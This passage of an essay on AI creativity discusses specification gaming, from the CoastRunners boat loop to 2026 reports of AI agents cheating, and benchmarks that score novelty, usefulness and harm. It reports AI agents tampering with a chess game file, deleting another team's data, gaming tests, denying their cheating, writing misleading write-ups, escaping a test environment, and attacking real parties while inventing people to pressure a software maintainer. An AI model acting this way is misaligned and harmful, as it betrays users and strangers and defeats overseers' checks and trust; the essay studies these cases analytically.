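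So the loop in CoastRunners has to be compared with what other players do, and by that standard it is less original than it looks. Players of Asteroids, a 1979 Atari arcade game, discovered that they could leave one rock drifting and shoot the flying saucers that kept arriving. Some ran up enormous scores this way without clearing the screen. Circling the lagoon applies the same idea to a racing game. Almost anything is new if described narrowly enough, so the loop is not very original even if nobody had done it at that spot in CoastRunners before.

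Dorin and Korb define creativity as making unlikely results likely, which gives a different answer. Hardly any human racer would spend the race in the lagoon, but a learner that receives only points is likely to end up looping there, because the loop earns the most. On this definition, any creativity belongs to the combination of training method and score, and the boat is only repeating a result on its later laps.

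The loop surprised the researchers mostly because of what they had assumed about the score. Anyone who had calculated the points per second would have expected it.

### Effective for which goal

Suppose the loop was new enough. It was an excellent solution by the written objective, a high score, but a complete failure by the designers' intention, since the boat never finished the race. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), teaching material on the value alignment problem, also separates the two and treats the score as a proxy for winning.

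The experiment had no user, but two users could value the same behaviour differently. A customer who wants a computer opponent to race against has no use for a burning boat in a lagoon. A tester looking for faults in the game would be delighted, because she can see from the loop that the scoring is broken.

Tests that judge value by the maker's goal don't settle the boat case, because they were written for people. The functional model relies on the maker's purpose, and a burglar who makes a tool is both the maker and the person with the purpose. With the boat, the maker and the one with the purpose may differ. The loop succeeds if the agent is the maker and points are its purpose, but it fails if the makers are the researchers who trained the agent. Gaut's test, that a thing be good of its kind, depends on which kind the judge names, since the loop is good as a way of scoring but bad as a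 way of racing.

Fosbury's jump also astonished people without breaking any rule. Everyone could accept it because the sport was about clearing a high bar, whereas the boat's targets only stood in for the race. Fosbury would be a better comparison for the boat if the athletics authorities had rewarded the number of jumps and he had hopped back and forth over a knee-high bar.

The boat kept to the rules but ignored the race, whereas other AI systems have broken the rules in pursuit of a win. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no normal games, and in 88 per cent of its runs it tampered with the game, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. Ward writes that "Nothing malfunctioned", since the models pursued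 the objective they had received. That is true if a win is whatever the computer records as one. But the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that nobody can win a game by breaking its rules, because the rules define what winning is. A man who moves his opponent's king while she is out of the room has not beaten her at chess.

People's intentions also include limits they don't state. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a model as aligned if it reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people have given it. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space rarely adds that it should leave other people's work alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test in which an agent with this task deleted a 9,100-megabyte file from a shared store while another team was still using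 it. The agent freed the space as instructed but harmed people who had given no instruction, so even a complete account of the user's wishes might leave them out.

### Whether anybody had the goal

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, and officials soon noticed live rats without tails. People had cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. This is specification gaming by humans, and the functional model applies to it easily because the rat catchers wanted the money and could have said so, whereas the boat had no use for its points.

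For Livingston, creativity is "a property manifested only by purposeful behaviour and its artifacts". If the boat's behaviour isn't purposeful, its loop is like an attractive arrangement of stones on a beach, and nobody needs to ask about its value. Currie and Turner reject this requirement and count evolution as creative, although it isn't an agent. They rely on Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring a space of possibilities, and changing the space itself. Evolution combines when a horse and a donkey produce a mule, explores when a population moves towards better adapted forms, and changes the space when single cells give rise to bodies with many specialised cells.

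Currie and Turner's account of exploration closely fits reinforcement learning. The possible ways of steering the boat form the landscape, the score gives the height at each point, and the loop in the lagoon is a peak. Anyone who calls evolution creative for this reason should say the same of the training that produced the loop. Currie and Turner also offer a second account, based on products, in which a process is creative if what it produces rewards a certain kind of aesthetic attention. The burning boat may do well by this standard, since people have enjoyed watching the clip for ten years.

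However, the boat differs from evolution in that somebody chose its reward. Nobody wrote an objective for natural selection, so a dinosaur's frill can't have satisfied it in the wrong way. Even if creativity doesn't require the agent to have intentions, the boat's designers had a goal, and its looping failed to serve that goal.

#### Reading a goal off behaviour

Watching an agent may not show what it is after. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It picked up the coin every time in training, so an observer would naturally have said that it wanted the coin. The same doubt applies to the boat. It may have learned something like "get points", or only a sequence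 of turns that works in that lagoon. Moving the targets would help to distinguish the two.

Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. This suggests that training can give a system something that works like a goal of its own, which may not match what its designers intended or its users want. The LessWrong essay *Your AIs don't do what you want* makes the stronger claim that the objective an AI states when it starts a task is only a proxy for what it is really doing, which is following a policy that training selected for scoring well. The experiment gives this claim some support, but the shift it found was one of degree.

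The case for agency is stronger for these systems than for the boat. The boat did its searching in training, over many thousands of attempts, while a language-model agent searches as it works. It reads the task, tries something, and tries something else if that fails, often with a written explanation of each step. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether this amounts to purpose or only resembles it.

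| Test, applied to the boat's loop | If the goal is a high score | If the goal is to win the race |
|---|---|---|
| It achieves its maker's purpose | Creative, if the agent is the maker and has a purpose | Not creative |
| It is an effective means, used on purpose | Creative, if the agent acts on purpose | Not creative |
| It is good of its kind and an agent made it | Creative, if the agent responds to reasons | Not creative |
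| It is new and somebody intended it | Creative, if the agent intended it | The same |
| Somebody imagined it and carried it through | Doubtful, since random trials are not imagination | The same |
| A new framework made it likely | Slightly creative, with the credit going to the training | The same |

The first three tests require value, and only their results change between the columns. Under these tests, whether the loop has value depends on whose goal counts, and we can't determine that from the loop itself.

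### Shortcuts by the agents of 2026

The boat harmed nobody. Today's agents write software, manage files and use the internet, and several organisations now count how often they take shortcuts.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent oversteps a limit, meets the goal in a way that defeats its point, or resorts to tampering with the scorer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. According to Faisal, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 per cent had an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 0.8 and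 62.8 per cent is meaningful.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined for cheating in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. When asked afterwards, models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute uses "cheating" for any action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

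#### The incident of July 2026

The most serious case came from the same institute's testing. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

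The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters, which ordinary customers can't do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. The report says there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" (the institute's quotation marks) and more transgressive problem-solving. The difficulty of the tasks explains only part of what happened, since agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

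On the functional model, the attempt on the software project was not creative, because it didn't work. It resembles the sound plot that the police stop, since the institute thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success. It is less clear whether the attempt was malevolent. The plan depended on deceiving somebody, which would be enough to make it malevolent if a person had devised it. But the agent often took the people involved to be part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulated copies and found the same belief, along with invalid justifications for it. They also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In a person, that combination would suggest self-deception or a convenient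 excuse, but nobody yet knows whether a model's direct answer or its conduct is the better guide to what it "believed".

Models' written explanations are limited evidence of how they reached a goal. UK AISI's study of cheating found that models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because the amount it writes varies from one action to the next. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Anyone who judges creativity by the process, as Hills and Bird do, and relies on the model's own account of that process will often have an incomplete record.

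### Familiar tricks

None of these organisations reports how many of the shortcuts were new. Gray Swan's rate measures how often agents take shortcuts, so an agent that uses the same dull trick in every run scores worse than one that finds a brilliant trick once.

The kinds of shortcut these sources list are mostly old. UK AISI names searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks that allowed them to skip verification steps, infer answers from information near the task, or tamper with the functions that check the result. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its automated tests. Pupils have long looked up answers in answer books. Volkswagen sold cars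 for years with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on only then, much like a program that works only for the cases it will be tested on.

Even the fake supporters had a precedent. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used free program. Somebody had hidden it there after a long campaign in which apparently invented users complained to the program's overworked maintainer and urged him to accept help. UK AISI calls the behaviour in its own incident "possible, sustained, and new". It was new for an AI system to do this to strangers without prompting, which is what matters to a safety institute, but people had already used the trick.

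Livingston's requirement of independence, which the boat met too easily, is very hard for a language model to meet, because even an unconscious memory of somebody else's method would violate it. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which presumably includes many accounts of fraud, cheating and software attacks. So when it uses a known trick, the trick most likely depends in some way on those accounts, although this would be hard to check in a particular case.

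Some shortcuts are original. A list of categories can't show which ones, because a category like "tampering with the scorer" is as broad as "fraud" and could include ingenious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The discovery of that flaw was new to the world. Most other shortcuts are best judged to fail the novelty condition, so the dispute over whether a harmful thing can have the right kind of value doesn't arise for them.

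### Praise, testing and blame

People can judge most of these cases without deciding whether the system was creative. The answer matters mainly to those who admire a result, design a test, or are accountable for the damage.

Admiration for a system's performance can hide its failure. When OpenAI used CoastRunners as a benchmark, its agent scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and a reader who saw only that result would have thought the agent was a superb racer. James Meigs of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, writes of the boat's "out-of-the-box strategy of not trying to win the race". The joke works because the score really was higher. Recent AI systems may also give flattering accounts of their own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes produce write-ups that persuade reviewers they have accomplished something when they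 haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating.

The scarcity of new tricks helps test designers, because they can close loopholes they know about. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The models still solved as many tasks as before. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones, so a clean record on standard tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones.

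Closing known loopholes does nothing about the unknown ones. OpenAI suggested letting an agent learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race and the agent would copy them. That would have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but it would also discourage the surprises that people want. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against Lee Sedol that it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. It is better to specify what the agent must not damage while pursuing its goal than to forbid everything unexpected. It is also better to watch what the agent does, because its explanations may leave out the part that matters. In the British incident, nobody had built a monitor to follow the test as it ran, and the alarm came from general security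 monitoring that detected unusual traffic.

#### Who has to answer for it

The third matter is responsibility. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm, lists the main cause of the boat race incident as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". Both labels are defensible, but together they make it sound as if nobody was responsible for the loop. People chose the score and assumed that it would stand for winning. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions with a high reward. The UK AISI report also acknowledges that the institute's own design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour.

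Calling the agent creative tends to shift credit to it, and may shift blame to it too. Bin Laden and the person whose plan he approved could both be held responsible, but an agent that a firm allows to work on its shared files can't be punished, sued or shamed. Surprise is also becoming a weaker excuse. In 2016 a researcher could honestly say that the lagoon had never occurred to her. But a firm that reads in a public table that a model cheats in a fifth of test runs, deploys it anyway and loses another team's work has accepted a known risk, just as Grünenthal did when it kept selling thalidomide after the first reports of nerve damage.

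### Leaving "creative" out of the report

There is a good case for leaving the word "creative" out of reports on what an AI system did. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat needs to know what the written objective was, what people meant by it, what method the agent used, whether anyone knew of that method beforehand, and who was harmed. Once a report states these facts, adding "creative" changes only its tone.

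Calling such a solution "creative" can mislead. The word sounds approving to many readers, whatever the writer intends, and it suggests that the system has ideas and motives, which is disputed. Moody (2026) makes the second complaint about "rogue" in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the important issues. An agent that deletes a colleague's file because that is the quickest way to free some space has not shown rebellion or imagination.

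A flat description could, however, lead people to underestimate what these systems can do, as the authorities often underestimated terrorist groups before a successful attack. Calling the means "unforeseen" addresses this reasonable worry better than calling them "creative", because it leads readers to ask who failed to foresee them. "Unforeseen" would be false of an answer copied from the internet, since the accurate description there is that somebody left the answers within reach.

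The advice to avoid the word "creative" applies to incident reports and test results. Philosophers who ask whether evolution or training can be creative need the word. Lehman and his colleagues needed it too, since their examples of towers and crashing opponents were part of a serious discussion of what selection can produce. A company also shouldn't drop the word only when the news is bad. If it calls AlphaGo's move creative and the boat's behavior in the lagoon a bug, although a search for reward produced both, it is using the word only for results it approves of, and so adopting Novitz's view of creativity without his arguments for it.

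## Scoring AI-generated ideas when usefulness and harm come apart

A test of machine creativity has to define "creative" in a way that a computer can score. Whoever designs the scoring formula decides whether a novel answer also has to be useful.

### Distance alone

The Divergent Association Task, which psychologists designed for people, does not measure value. A participant writes ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program then turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the distances between all pairs of words. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "treaty."

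In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave the unrelated-words task to a range of language models and scored their answers alongside lists of nouns drawn at random by computer from a dictionary database. No family of models beat the random lists. Thinking of unrelated words takes a person some effort, so the score may reveal something about that person, but a computer can produce such words without having any ideas. Dorin and Korb's definition would give random drawing no credit because it is an old method, but the task scores only the list, not the method that produced it.

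Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word. The ten nouns still have to differ from one another, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. A model's novelty score counts only if its words are reliably closer to the cues than random words are. This is a weak sort of value condition, and every model met it, so it did not affect the ranking.

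### Answers that have to work

Computer code allows a stricter condition, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, used this to build a score called NeoGauge. They took 199 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and had GPT-4 solve each one. They then banned a technique it had used, such as a particular kind of loop, and asked again, repeating this until there were up to five bans.

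A model's program scores zero unless it passes every test and avoids the banned techniques. If it does both, its score is the share of its techniques that appear in none of 30 human solutions to the same problem. Such a program with three techniques, one of them new, scores 1/3.

Of the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, GPT-4 was the most creative by this measure. With no bans, 4.5 per cent of its techniques were new on average, and its overall score was 1.0 per cent. With five bans, the share of new techniques rose to 15.3 per cent, but no program both worked and obeyed the bans, so the overall score was zero. Judged by novelty alone, GPT-4 would have seemed more than three times as creative with five bans as with none.

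With five bans, two of the 97 programs (2.1 per cent) passed their tests but scored zero, so both must have used a banned technique. NeoGauge scores them the same as the 95 programs that didn't work, which is fair in a contest. Anyone interested in unwanted behaviour would want to separate the programs that failed from those that succeeded by breaking the rules.

Later benchmarks differ in how they combine the two halves. *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses separate scores for correctness and novelty on the NeoGauge problems, and includes the word-distance task as well. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) scores usefulness, originality and surprise, and has another AI model rate open-ended work such as stories. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) puts the word-distance task beside one with a single right answer, in which the model has to find the link between distant words.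 (For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", it is "cheese".)

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to NeoGauge. In its 1,859 programming problems, a model must either combine programs from different fields or work without the usual methods. The score multiplies correctness by novelty, measured as distance from the source programs or from an ordinary solution rather than from what people have written. The automatic rankings agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a correlation of 0.78). Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved fewer than 60 per cent of the problems at the first attempt.

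None of these formulas includes a term for harm. If a problem asked for a program that steals passwords, and the tests checked that it did, a working and unusual program would score highly.

### Ten ideas for lost luggage

Suppose an airline asks a chatbot for ten ways to reunite passengers with lost luggage. Seven are ordinary, such as using larger labels. The eighth is to sew a child's drawing onto each suitcase so that nobody takes the wrong one. The ninth is to read out the contents of unclaimed bags over the loudspeakers. This would help thieves but not the owners, who are usually in another city by then. The tenth is to teach suitcases to feel homesick. The ratings below, from 0 to 1, are invented.

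| Idea | Novelty | Usefulness to anybody | Novelty × usefulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven ordinary ideas | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Child's drawing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Loudspeakers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Homesick suitcases | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The list averages 0.34 on novelty alone, with the homesick suitcases scoring the same as the drawing. Multiplying novelty by usefulness removes the suitcases' contribution and lowers the average to 0.20, but the loudspeakers still score the same as the drawing.

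The airline might argue that only usefulness to its passengers should count, in which case the loudspeakers score zero and the average drops to 0.128. The most worrying idea on the list then gets the same score as the silliest one, just as NeoGauge gives zero both to a program that breaks the rules and to one that doesn't work.

A separate harm rating, preferably from different raters, avoids this. The airline learns that the list scores 0.20 and that one of its ten ideas is rated 0.9 for harm.

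Any single total that includes harm has a drawback, because good scores elsewhere can hide a dangerous idea. Suppose each idea's score is multiplied by one minus its harm. The loudspeakers then score 0.72 × 0.1, or 0.072, and the average is 0.135. A chatbot that offered a second useless idea in place of the loudspeakers would score 0.128, almost the same. Minh Kim proposes a formula that combines originality and utility and has room for further components, such as surprise. Harm could be one of them, but the total would have the same drawback.

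### Whether one ability produces both

The drawing and the loudspeakers could easily come from the same search for unusual ways to handle a suitcase. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar approach to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. A model would generate freely, and its results would then be checked for usefulness. The paper notes that people once dismissed Copernicus's view of the solar system as an error. This comparison is too generous to hallucinations, since Copernicus had years of calculation behind him. Still, if checking separates good ideas from bad ones, the result depends on who does the checking, and a thief would keep a different idea from the airline's list than the airline would.

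The number of ideas a person produces and how harmful those ideas are seem to depend partly on different things. Ceballos and colleagues linked past malevolent behaviour to more malevolent revenge ideas, and found that students who thought themselves good at solving everyday problems produced more ideas. Both relationships were weak, and a language model has no past grudges, so these findings are only weak evidence about AI.

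To test whether models use the same ability to produce harmless and harmful ideas, researchers could give them the revenge stories that psychologists use with people, along with harmless problems of similar difficulty, and rate all the answers for novelty, effectiveness and harm. The coding benchmarks and the word lists don't allow this comparison because they contain no such tasks. If the models that did well on the harmless problems also produced the most effective revenge, that would be good evidence of a single ability. Cheating by AI agents already suggests that there is one, since finding a way round a test's rules probably takes much the same skill as finding a solution within them.

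If researchers excluded a model's refusals, as Ceballos and colleagues excluded a student's, they would leave out the main effect of its safety training. If they scored refusals as zero, a model that refuses to plan revenge would get the same score as one that can't. It would be better to report how often the model refuses and score only the answers it gives.

### Whether safety training makes models less original

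Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This stage is meant to make the model helpful as well as safe, so comparing models before and after it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

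Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers were more alike. Each model also completed the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's descriptions of Hopper, a computing pioneer, fell into a few distinct groups, and when Mohammadi steered the model away from its usual wording, it returned to it.

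A third experiment measured how open each model's choice of the next word (or part of a word) was by calculating the entropy of its five most likely options. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. It is about 2.3 if all five options have a probability of 0.2, and about 0.3 if one has 0.96 and the others 0.01 each. The base model's average entropy was significantly higher.

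Mohammadi defines creativity as variety and does not consider whether the output has value. A model that gave Hopper a different birthplace each time would count as more creative by this definition, even though it would be wrong more often. The experiments show that the chat model repeated itself more, but they don't show that it produced fewer good ideas.

More recent work supports the finding about variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) summarises research in which models did worse at open-ended creativity after this kind of training. It attributes the loss to the training data, so changing how words are selected from the finished model's output doesn't reverse it. Nakajima and colleagues found that larger, more advanced models kept closer to the cue word and were less novel than smaller ones. They suggest safety training as one possible cause, along with size and training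 to follow instructions, but say their results can't establish it.

Size may explain a good part of this. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger ones wrote more correct programs, while novelty fell or levelled off. All of the models had instruction training, so its presence or absence can't explain the difference.

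Making a model's text safer doesn't have to make it less varied. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) adjusted five models as they wrote, instead of retraining them. The models produced safe text more often, and their sentences were as varied as before, though slightly less coherent. Designers of safety methods now check whether variety is lost. *DNAlign* (2026), for example, measures how varied a model's responses are. But varied sentences can all express the same idea, so these tests don't show whether the ideas are still original.

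Variety isn't always desirable either. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) observes that safety calls for uniform output while creative work benefits from variety. A chatbot should refuse a dangerous request every time, but a novelist who asks for ten endings wants them to differ in more than wording.

Researchers can't tell from a lower novelty score alone which ideas a model stopped producing after safety training. In the luggage example, the airline might have lost the drawing, the loudspeakers or the homesick suitcases, and only the drawing would be a real loss. To find out which, researchers would have to rate the same model's ideas before and after safety training, scoring novelty, usefulness and harm separately.

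### Adding authenticity and intention

A chatbot's idea can be new and effective, and so meet the standard definition of creativity. Some psychologists conclude that the definition needs more conditions. In *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity*, Runco (2023) considers adding surprise, value, authenticity and intentionality, and finds the last two the most useful for distinguishing human from artificial creativity. In *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI* (2025), he argues that AI has no self to express, no motivation of its own, and no habit of finding problems unprompted, and calls its output "pseudo-creativity". Kharkhurin and Corazza (2026), in *The authenticity gap*, likewise treat AI as a tool that lacks the experience behind authentic human work.

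Whether an idea is intentional and authentic has little bearing on its value. If a passenger and a chatbot both suggested sewing drawings onto suitcases, the idea would be equally new, useful and harmless in both cases, but only the passenger's would count as authentic. The sadist meets both conditions, because he builds his torture device on purpose and it expresses who he is. Someone who required intention and authenticity but not value would therefore exclude the chatbot's harmless idea and admit the torture device.

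Authenticity affects value when people want a thing because of who made it. A letter of condolence is worth less to a widow if she learns that a chatbot wrote it. An inventor's intentions also help determine whether a harmful idea counts as malevolent. But the loudspeakers would help thieves no matter who thought of them, so raters can score harm without considering who had the idea or why.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI lacks. In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) classed the inability to test and select among one's own answers as one of the "easy" problems of machine creativity, and intentionality and self-awareness as the hard one. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes systems that now run their own code, correct it, and return it only when it meets every requirement. This goes a long way towards solving the problem of testing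 and selecting answers, but it doesn't address intentionality or self-awareness.

In *Creativity Reconsidered*, a revised version of their case against requiring intention, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) propose that a creative system must instead be able to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. A machine that made one fine painting and then broke down would not qualify. Signs of this ability include a stated intention, a record of successes and a response to obstacles. The three also note that people regularly call the design of torture devices creative, so they still need a sense of "valuable" that covers such devices. The standard definition had this problem before anyone asked about AI.
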